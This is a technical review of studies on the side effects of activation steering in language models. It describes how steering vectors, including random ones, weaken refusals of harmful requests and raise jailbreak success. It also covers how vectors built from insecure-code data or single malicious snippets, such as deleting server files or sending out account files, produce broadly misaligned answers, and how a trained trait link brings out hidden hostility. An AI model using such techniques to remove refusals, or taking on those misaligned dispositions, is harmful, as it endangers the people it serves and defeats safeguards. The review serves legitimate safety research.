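In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked at safety more closely, using 18 existing datasets. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward three goals: removing refusal, reducing hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and reducing social bias. They tried five steering methods and measured how much each one changed scores it was not meant to change. They call this entanglement and calculate it as a root mean square, by squaring the changes, averaging them and taking the square root. The results below are in percentage points.

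| Behavior that changed | When removing refusal | When reducing hallucination | When reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behavior, such as flattery or posing as a person | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

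Removing refusal also changed hallucination by 3.2 points. Of 990 changes, 515 were for the worse, 343 were for the better and 132 were zero. Harmful changes make up 84% of the sum of squared changes, because they tended to be larger and squaring gives large changes more weight.

Three of the five methods add a vector, while the other two remove a direction by subtracting however much of it each activation contains. With the standard settings, only the removal methods worked against refusal. In validation, the models answered 54 to 80% of harmful requests after a direction was removed, and at most 7% after a vector was added. The large figures for social behavior and moral judgment in the refusal column therefore probably reflect the loss of refusals more than the effect of adding a fixed vector.

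Steering toward the same goal had different side effects in different models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text shifted Gemma-2-2B's answers to political questions to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Across the benchmark, hallucination steering shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Removing refusal badly damaged moral judgment in Llama-3.1-8B but barely affected it in Qwen2.5-7B.

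Side effects also depended on the steering method. On Llama-3.1-8B, a mean-difference vector and a principal-component vector both reduced made-up facts, but the principal-component vector also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while the mean-difference vector made them worse. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, steering often worked better against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

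### Five agent traits and one disposition

Steering vectors with different labels sometimes do mostly the same thing. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Yap used them to steer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The model worked as an agent on 50 tasks and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question.

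Yap derived these steering vectors using sparse autoencoders rather than plain averages. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. After training them, Yap fitted a linear model to find which features separated prompts that call for a trait from prompts that discourage it, then converted that model's weights into a steering vector.

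All five vectors, including the deference vector, made the agent less likely to ask the user anything. No vector had its largest effect on the measure of its own trait. The persistence vector, for instance, lowered measured persistence (Cohen's d of −0.52) and raised measured autonomy by much more (1.29). Yap concludes that the vectors mainly act on one disposition, whether to go ahead alone or defer to the user.

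The measures exaggerate this result. The autonomy score is 1 if the agent asks no questions and 0 otherwise, and the deference score is the reverse, so one cannot change without the other. An agent that does nothing also counts as autonomous, and the unsteered agent used no tools in 38% of the tasks. The persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly stopped the agent from asking questions and increased its other tool use only a little. The deference result is also less surprising because Yap defined deference partly as taking instructions literally and holding back suggestions, and an agent that behaves this way may well ask fewer questions.

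The remaining vectors, for autonomy, tool use and deference, each made the agent ask less and do more, though what it did differed. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. Under the tool-use vector, applied at a higher strength, 88% were web searches. The evidence, which comes from one model, supports a shared disposition behind three of the five traits.

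### Three causes

Steering one trait can change another in at least three ways. First, the contrastive texts used to build the vector may differ in both traits, as when the casual texts for a formal-tone vector also contain more refusals. Better texts would fix only this problem. Second, the model may represent the two traits together, so that even well-matched texts produce a vector containing both. Third, the vector may contain only the declared trait at the layer where the user adds it, but later layers may then change another trait in response. For example, a formal activation might lead later layers to predict the rest of an official letter, including its cautious disclaimers.

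The clearest evidence on mixed texts comes from a small experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). It made vectors for ten concepts, first from texts on a natural range of topics and then from skewed sets in which about 90% of the texts shared one topic. With the skewed sets, vectors computed from averages pointed largely toward the shared topic (cosine similarity 0.849), and their steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural sets. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. A user would probably notice that a vector had lost almost half its effect, but a milder imbalance weakens the declared trait much less and is harder to notice.

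*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less obvious mixture in a vector meant to help models recognize when two sentences contradict each other. On these items, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment" (that one sentence follows from the other), so the difference between success and failure was also the difference between two labels. One version of the vector cut accuracy on true entailments to 44.2%, a drop that would not show up in a test made up only of contradictions.

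Mixed texts could also explain some of the elaboration pattern. Prompts that call for clear explanations of policy plausibly call for fuller answers too, so a vector made from them would contain both traits. The controls in Ong and colleagues' study don't show whether this happened. Siu and colleagues' political results are harder to explain by the texts alone, because the same datasets led to opposite shifts in two models. However, the best layer and strength also differed between the models.

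The best evidence on traits that a model represents together comes from an experiment that deliberately linked them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Another is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and a third likes owls and acacia trees. After training, the model showed none of the second traits in normal use.

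Hahm and colleagues then made a steering vector for the first trait only and added it to the trained model. This brought out the second trait in up to 60% of answers when that trait was a love of acacias, 90% when it was a wish to conquer humanity, and 70% when it was hostility to friendships. Similar steering never brought out the second trait in a model that had not been trained on the documents, so the documents created the link. The percentages are less certain because each is the highest from many combinations of layer and strength. With ten test questions per behavior, a difference of ten points is probably one answer.

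Natural examples are more ambiguous. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly the same way, and suggests that the two traits often occur together in training text. This explanation is plausible but untested. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vectors for agreeableness and openness also overlapped, and making all the trait vectors perpendicular weakened steering substantially. If the overlaps were only an accident of the contrastive texts, removing them should have weakened steering less.

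Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause entanglement, but say their data cannot test this. Ong and colleagues' results with random vectors are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which any strong steering vector disturbs many features because it happens to overlap slightly with each of them. Features with related meanings might still overlap more than they would by chance.

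Mixed texts and shared directions should both make the steering vector point partly toward the second trait's vector, while conversion by later layers need not. Hahm and colleagues tested for this overlap by removing the second trait's direction from each vector and steering again. The second traits still appeared, in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers, so later layers probably contribute to the effect. The test is not conclusive, because many directions can produce the same behavior (Jacob G-W's 800 vectors for writing code are an extreme case), and removing one may leave others in place.

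Ong and colleagues' matrix supports the same conclusion. The similarity between two vectors explains at most 23% of the variation in their side effects, and in some pairs the sign of the effect depends on which behavior is steered. Yap's vectors are also nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.086, but most belong to different layers, so their cosines mean little. The tool-use and risk-taking vectors do share a layer and have a cosine of −0.065. Both made the agent ask less, but only the tool-use vector made it do more, so this pair supports conversion into at most one part of the shared disposition, namely asking less.

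### Why a side effect is not yet concealed

A side effect counts as concealed only if it is large enough to matter and the user's own checks miss it. Most of the effects in the matrix are too small to matter. On average, each vector had one or two side effects larger than half a point on Gemma-3-4B, and about seven on each of the other two models. Many of these larger effects belong to the elaboration pattern, and anyone who reads a few answers will notice that they are longer and fuller.

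The changes that Siu and colleagues measured are easier to miss. Reasoning scores, which users are likely to check, changed by about one point, while social behavior scores changed by 4 to 13 points. A vector can therefore make a model flatter its users more while barely changing its reasoning scores, and a user who tests only reasoning and the declared trait would not notice.

Averaging across prompts can hide a side effect even in a broad test. Ong and colleagues pooled their six sets of prompts, so a change of 0.6 points that occurred only on borderline-harmful requests would appear in the matrix as 0.1, at or below the limit of detection. The side effect in the Ducky model is even harder to detect. Asking the trained model about friends in the ordinary way does not reveal its hostility to friendships, and neither does testing the vector on the original model. The hostility appears once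 something brings out the duck style in the trained model, which the vector can do at a suitable layer and strength, as can further training on that style. Even a system prompt that asks only for the duck style produced the hostility in 45% of answers, so a tester who thought to try such prompts could find the link without the vector.

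## Does overlap with the refusal direction explain weakened refusals?

Several teams have found that vectors built for purposes unrelated to safety make models refuse fewer harmful requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The simplest explanation for a rise in this rate is that the vector points partly against the refusal direction, so adding it also subtracts some refusal. If this fully explained the rise, a vector could be screened by computing its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. One study strongly supports this explanation, but two others found no sign of the expected relationship.

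### Vectors with harmless purposes

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data and tested them on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the compliance vector, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening words of a refusal and of a helpful answer, then took the main axis separating the two sets of activations. The other vector makes a model answer in JSON, a machine-readable data format, and is the average difference in activations between requests with and without an added instruction to use JSON.

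Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised it on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

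Steering also made the model more vulnerable to software that rewords a request until the model answers. One such program succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Steering raised the success rates of two other programs, but they were tested on only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's gains of 4 and 6 points amount to two and three requests.

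The compliance vector is a refusal vector with the sign reversed, so it is less surprising that it weakens refusals, even though the texts used to make it contain nothing harmful. The JSON vector is a better example of a second behavior that a user would not expect.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tried vectors with no purpose at all. They steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 1,000 random directions each and sent 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. On average, a random vector made Llama-3.1-8B answer 4.6% of them and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. (Quoted ranges differ because Korznikov and colleagues first reported 2 to 27% for random steering and lowered this to 1 to 13% in a revision of February 2026.)

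They also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, at a slightly later layer, and again got 4.6%. Of these, 353 made the model answer at least five of the requests, and the most effective one made it answer 35. The most effective features had harmless-sounding labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". Random steering at the same relative strength lowered Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam by less than 1%.

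In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) cover the widest range of models, testing nine trait vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The traits include flattery, openness, a survival instinct and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For each trait, they used multiple-choice questions to compare the activations at an answer letter that expresses the trait with those at a letter that does not.

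The experiment used 100 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, with an instruction that forbids the usual refusal phrases, and with an instruction to begin with a given agreeable sentence. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On unchanged requests, the rate usually changed by less than 15 points. One exception was a vector for self-awareness, which raised the rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a simple attack prompt.

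Steering mostly changed scores on an exam and a trivia test by less than 5 points. The trivia scores are hard to interpret, because each of the four Qwen models had the same score, to the decimal, without steering and with every vector. A vector that changes how a model answers would normally change at least a few trivia answers.

### The case for overlap

The names of the traits do not reliably predict what happens to refusal. Steering toward flattery generally weakened it, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs strengthened it. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the vectors' directions. They computed a refusal direction r̂ for each model by Arditi and colleagues' method and measured its cosine with each trait vector. They then calculated how fast the attack success rate (ASR) rose with steering strength:

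slope = (ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5) / 3

For each model, they fitted a straight line through the nine vectors:

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂)

The overlap explanation predicts a negative γ₁, because a vector that points toward refusal should lower the attack success rate. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and request form, γ₁ was negative and statistically significant. The table gives the share of the variation in slopes that the cosine explains.

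| Model | Unchanged requests | Refusal language forbidden | Agreeable opening required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 88% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 64% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 98% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 91% | 88% |

The cosine failed to explain the variation in only one test, which used the smallest model with the agreeable opening. Steering changed that model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, which left little to explain. That may not be the full reason, since the average change for Llama-2-7B on unchanged requests was almost as small, and the cosine explained 90% of the variation there.

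The fitted lines can be steep. On Qwen2.5-14B with the agreeable opening, γ₁ is −181, so two vectors whose cosines differ by 0.1 should differ by about 18 points of attack success for each unit of strength, compared with about 4 points on Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues infer that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, but on unchanged requests γ₁ lies between −20 and −29 for all four Qwen models, and its magnitude doesn't grow steadily with model size. Strength 1 also adds each vector at its original length, so it may not change every model's activations by the same amount.

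Results on harmless requests give some further support to the overlap explanation. The self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, and a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points toward refusal, increased them. Reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects on harmful requests.

The percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Each line is fitted to nine vectors whose cosines fall into two groups, so a good fit may show little more than a difference between the groups. The six models are also not independent tests, because the same nine traits recur in each. Some of the overlap probably comes from the texts, because answers that oppose LGBTQ rights resemble harmful content, and the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

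### Subtracting the overlap

To test whether the overlap causes the change, Li and colleagues subtracted it from each vector before steering:

v⊥ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

If v has length 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with r̂, its component along r̂ is −2r̂. Subtracting that component leaves a vector perpendicular to r̂ with a length of 9.8. If the original vector weakens refusal more than the edited one, the removed component must have contributed, since the only other change is a 2% loss of length, which is too small to matter much.

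The subtraction reduced the average absolute change in attack success by about 15 to 25% for the five larger models and by 11% for Qwen2.5-3B. This is causal evidence that overlap contributes to the effect, but roughly four-fifths of it remains. On Qwen2.5-14B with the agreeable opening, the average fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Small random shifts would keep this average above zero because absolute changes can't cancel, but they can't account for 17 points.

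The cosine can therefore predict most of the differences between vectors even though the measured overlap causes only a small part of them. A vector that points against r̂ may also point against other directions that affect refusal, and subtracting the overlap with r̂ leaves those in place. Li and colleagues suggest this, and also that later layers may rebuild the removed part. Either possibility would limit how well subtraction restores refusals.

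### The evidence against overlap

Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine between the refusal direction and each of the 30 features that most weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The average was 0.027, and the seven values they list range from −0.022 to 0.024. These values are hardly larger than the 0.016 typical of random directions in this model. They conclude that simple alignment with the refusal direction is not the main mechanism.

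The test can't exclude a small contribution. It covers only the most harmful features, so it doesn't show whether the harmless ones have different cosines. The steering was also strong. Korznikov and colleagues set the strength at 0.75 times the average length of an activation, so a feature with a cosine of −0.02 still moves the activation against refusal by 1.5% of that average. Whether this is enough to make the model answer depends on how close it already is to answering.

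Korznikov and colleagues' other results are harder to explain with a single direction. If every feature worked by weakening the same refusal signal, a feature that made the model answer the most firmly refused requests should also make it answer those it refuses less firmly. They found only a weak tendency of this kind. A feature that worked on one category of harmful request was often hardly more likely than average to work on another.

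Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features made the model answer at least one request. If overlap with a single refusal direction explained this, and features pointed toward refusal as often as away from it, we would expect about half of them to make the model refuse more firmly. The judge's errors probably inflate the count a little, since people who checked 100 answers it had called harmful found 6 to be safe.

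Random vectors that weaken refusals may still share a component. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each gotten the model to comply with the same request, then scaled the average to the usual length. On Falcon3-7B, the attack success rate on other requests was 63.4% with the average, compared with 5.7% for random vectors. Averaging cancels what the vectors do not share. If each of 20 otherwise unrelated vectors has a cosine of 0.02 with some direction, their rescaled average has a cosine of about √20 × 0.02, or 0.09. The shared component could therefore be too small to notice in any one vector, and it need not lie along the measured refusal direction. The gain varied widely between models and did not appear on Qwen2.5-32B.

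Ong and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its measured effect on how strictly the model refuses. If overlap explained the weakened refusals, the correlation should be positive. They found correlations of −0.22 on Gemma-3-4B, −0.13 on Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 on Qwen2.5-7B, using 46 to 51 vectors per model. The 95% confidence intervals all include zero, with upper limits of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19. The true correlation could be zero or slightly positive, but it is very unlikely to be strong enough for a useful safety check.

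### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. Almost everything else differed.

| On Qwen2.5-7B | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 9, from multiple-choice answers | 47, from contrasting prompts |
| Steered layer | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, in three forms | 96 prompts, 16 of them borderline-harmful |
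| Outcome | Share of harmful requests answered | Strictness of refusal, scored from 1 to 4 |
| Result | Cosine explains 85–92% of the variation | Correlation of −0.11 |

The most important difference is probably the outcome measured. Only a sixth of Ong and colleagues' prompts give the model much reason to refuse, so their average can hide a large change in refusal. Their scoring also counts heavy caveats as strictness, and a vector for fuller answers might add caveats without making the model refuse. They acknowledge that their test does not measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). But diluting a real positive correlation should only push it toward zero, so dilution does not explain why all three estimates are negative, although chance could.

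The two teams probably also used different refusal directions. Ong and colleagues appear to have used their own steering vector for strict refusal rather than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. This choice could matter, since Joad and colleagues' refusal directions overlapped only partly. The steering layer could matter too. Li and colleagues steered in the region where the refusal direction is most prominent, while a vector added at layer 13 passes through six more layers that can transform it.

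The choice of vectors may also matter. Li and colleagues' traits have clearly positive or negative overlap with refusal. Many of Ong and colleagues' vectors concern analogies, code comments and the like, which may overlap with refusal less. If most cosines with the refusal direction are close together, even a real effect produces a low correlation.

Steering strength also helps explain why studies disagree about random vectors. In Ong and colleagues' control, random vectors hardly changed the scores, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. But the normal strength on Gemma-3-4B was often just 0.02 times the average activation length, so 7.5 times that is only 0.15. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.5 to 0.75 in their main tests. Random vectors may do much more harm at these higher strengths.

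### Refusal has more than one direction

A cosine with one refusal direction can be misleading if the model has several. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by training directions instead of averaging activations. They rewarded a direction for three things: making the model refuse harmless requests when added, making it answer harmful requests when removed, and leaving its answers to harmless requests unchanged when removed. They then trained several perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …, b_N together, so that every mixture of the form

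r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

would also control refusal. Such a set of mixtures is a cone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions.

A vector that points against b₂ can therefore weaken refusal even if its cosine with b₁ is exactly 0. This could also explain why so much of the effect remained after Li and colleagues' subtraction. If a vector pointed equally against five perpendicular directions that mattered equally, subtracting one would remove a fifth of the effect, close to what they found. The match is only suggestive, because a refusal direction made by averaging probably mixes several of these directions.

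The averaged refusal direction affects more than refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed it from Gemma 2 2B, the model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a trained refusal direction lowered the score only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the trained direction. Some of what Li and colleagues subtracted may therefore have had little to do with refusal.

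### How perpendicular directions interact

Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other later, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose v and r both have length 1 and are perpendicular, r strengthens refusal, and a later layer contains a unit that computes

ReLU(v·h − 2)

and subtracts that amount of r from the activation. If v·h is normally 0, the unit does nothing. Steering with v at a strength of 1 still leaves it off. At a strength of 5, it subtracts 3r and refusal weakens. The cosine between v and r is 0 throughout, so Li and colleagues' subtraction would change nothing. A test at low strength wouldn't reveal the problem either.

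Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition than being perpendicular. Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on either one doesn't change the model's representation of the other across the layers. They found several refusal directions that meet this condition, which suggests that the models have more than one mechanism for refusing. A vector could weaken one mechanism without affecting the others, which might be why Korznikov and colleagues' features worked on only some requests.

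A declared behavior can also interfere with refusal directly. Refusals usually begin with an apology, while a JSON answer begins with a bracket. Xiong and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities with and without steering and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests. They argue that a model that begins with something other than a refusal tends to go on to answer. The JSON vector could weaken refusal in this way without pointing against any refusal direction at the layer where the user adds it.

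They also report that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at layer 30, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. This is weaker evidence, because the mapping method (t-SNE) distorts distances and the model doesn't use the line dividing the map. The two percentages are also nearly equal, although compliance steering weakened refusal more.

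### An experiment that would settle it

A first step would be to test Li and colleagues' nine vectors, Ong and colleagues' 47, and some random ones on Qwen2.5-7B, at the same layers and strengths relative to activation length. For each vector, the experimenters would measure the share of harmful requests answered and the strictness score, and compute the vector's cosine with both kinds of refusal direction. If the cosine predicts harmful answers but not strictness, the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. If it predicts harmful answers for the nine vectors but not for the 47, the original result depends on which traits Li and colleagues picked.

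To find the cause, the experimenters would then edit each vector so that its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.2, 0 or 0.2, while keeping its length and the direction of the rest of the vector the same. As a control, they would make equal edits along an unrelated direction. If overlap is the main cause, attack success should closely follow the edited cosine and return almost to normal when the cosine is 0.

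If refusal does not return to normal, the experimenters could add the vector that has a cosine of 0 with the refusal direction and, in every later layer, hold the activation's component along that direction at its value without steering. If refusal then returned to normal, that would mean the vector causes later layers to reduce this component. If the model still answered harmful requests, the experimenters could do the same for every direction in the refusal cone. If that also failed to restore refusal, the cause would probably lie outside the known refusal directions, for example in the opening words of the answer.

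## Can a direction learned from one narrow task change a model's general character?

Training on a narrow task can do more than weaken refusal. It can change a model so broadly that it recommends crimes in reply to innocent questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

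In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and also got it with other narrow training data, including bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Their main control presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. This result may not carry over to smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter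 Qwen model, the insecure-code versions gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

A steering vector fitted to a coding task could also change the model's general character, and coding tests would be unlikely to reveal that change.

### A vector from one code example

Jacob Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, showed that a single example can be enough. He gave Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a request for a Python web server and the first lines of a harmless answer, then used gradient descent to find a vector that made a malicious continuation more likely. He trained one vector for each of four malicious snippets. One snippet deletes every file on the server, one sends out the server's user account file, and the other two let an outsider run commands on the server.

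He did not push the snippet's probability as high as possible. The training minimized

(log p_v − 0.75 log p₀)²

where p_v is the probability of the snippet when the steered model answers a harmless request, and p₀ is its probability when the unsteered model answers a request for malicious code. For one snippet, Dunefsky put p₀ at about 1 in 10 billion, which makes the target roughly 1 in 30 million. A user who checked whether the vector makes the model write that snippet would almost never see it.

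The code vectors alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky trained a separate anti-refusal vector and added it to them. He then sampled 150 to 200 answers to each of the eight questions from the original study and compared them with answers from the unsteered model and from the model with only the anti-refusal vector. A judge model rated far more answers as harmful with the code vectors than in either comparison. Word counts in the first 100 answers show the same difference. When he asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, "suppress" appeared in 3 to 19 answers with the code vectors and in none without them. With one code vector, 17 answers named Hitler as a dinner guest, compared with none without the code vectors.

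The anti-refusal vector accounts for part of the change. On a question about gender roles, "nurturing" appeared in 26 answers with that vector alone, in 2 to 33 with a code vector added, and in none from the unsteered model. Dunefsky gives no scores for the code vectors alone, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they would change the answers without the anti-refusal vector.

Steering strength also changed the kind of misalignment. With one of the vectors, low strengths left most answers normal, moderate strengths produced general talk of crushing dissent, and high strengths produced answers about hacking and code. Dunefsky suggests, in an explanation he calls "extremely speculative", that at moderate strength only the general part of the vector makes sense in an unrelated conversation. If he is right, a vector's narrow origin is easiest to see at strengths too high for practical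 use.

The four vectors point in partly similar directions, but they do not share a single "misalignment direction". Their cosine similarities with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, far above the 0.014 typical of random directions in this model but far below the 1 of identical directions. A vector that Dunefsky trained to produce the answer "Killing all humans" had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with each of them.

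### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built their vectors from fine-tuned models instead. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same coding requests, without the answers. The steering vector for each layer is the average difference between the two versions' activations at that layer. They added these vectors to the original model's activations at two to four neighboring layers, during the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer.

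They tested the models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. GPT-4.1 also scored the harmful answers from 0 to 100 on how much unneeded programming content they contained.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | Code score: fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 44 | 7 |
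| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 40 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 40 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 33 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 50 | 8 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model, and the answers contained less leftover code. (The fine-tuned Llama's score of 50 rests on two answers.) Someone reading the steered model's harmful answers would have little reason to suspect that the vector came from coding data. On Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from three other narrow datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations) also raised the rate of harmful answers.

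The gap between steering and fine-tuning on that model is less certain than it looks in the table, because Cao and colleagues elsewhere report 33.6% instead of 23.3% for what appears to be the same configuration. A larger problem is that they tested the steered models only on harmful requests. Answering one is a failure to refuse, which Betley and colleagues distinguish from emergent misalignment, since a model can refuse such requests and still give malicious answers to open questions. The results are therefore better evidence about refusal than about general character. They also don't show whether the vectors still make a model write insecure code.

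The best control was a vector built in the same way from a model trained to answer coding requests with secure code. It produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the text was coherent. So fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce the harmful answers, and the insecure code matters. However, Cao and colleagues didn't rescale the two vectors to the same length, so part of the difference in their effects could come from length.

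As steering strength increased, coherent harmful answers became more common and then disappeared. With the vector added at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, they made up 0.3% of all answers at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. The rate fell because the model stopped producing coherent answers, not because it became safe again. At strength 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At strength 5, the highest, almost none were coherent, so a tester who counted only coherent harmful answers there would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

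### Adapters that act like steering vectors

It may seem odd that a fixed vector can reproduce so much of what fine-tuning does. Part of the reason lies in how people usually fine-tune these models. They keep the original weights and train a small addition called an adapter. In its simplest form, known as rank 1, an adapter at one place in the model adds

b(a·x)

to the output, where x is the input and training sets the vectors a and b. This amounts to a steering vector b whose strength, a·x, depends on the text. An adapter of rank 64 adds up to 64 such terms.

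In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that even rank-64 adapters mostly use one direction. In one task, they trained Gemma-3-12B to choose the riskier of two options, without labelling which was riskier, and then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker. In others, the model had to work out which city or mathematical function a code name stood for. They recorded what a single-layer adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions pointed along the same line.

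Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on these tasks, and one learned a behavior that depends on a cue in the prompt. For a model trained to choose safely, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the general concept and training finds a vector that activates it. But the vectors for the city and function tasks acted only on the code names, and retraining from different random starts gave vectors with little in common.

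Emergent misalignment does not reduce neatly to one vector. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, an Alignment Forum post, vectors taken from misaligned adapters reproduced only part of the adapters' effect when added at one layer. Cao and colleagues restricted their vector to fewer dimensions and tested it on Qwen3.5-27B. The model gave no harmful answers with one dimension, while 13.4% of its answers were harmful with ten.

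### Why a narrow task can favor a general direction

One explanation is that a shorter vector can fit narrow data if it points along a general direction. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model fits the examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving the activations one unit along a general "harmful assistant" direction lowers the loss by 2, while moving them one unit along a direction that affects only code lowers it by 1. For small changes, the vector of length 1 that lowers the loss fastest is (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45), which points mostly along the general direction. A vector that used only the code direction would have to be about 2.2 times as long to lower the loss by the same amount. The loss doesn't measure harm done elsewhere, because all the examples are about code.

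Two related groups of studies support this account. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different narrow datasets moved along nearly the same direction. In 2026, they argued that training finds the broad solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. To avoid broad misalignment, they added a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule, looking for models that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples.

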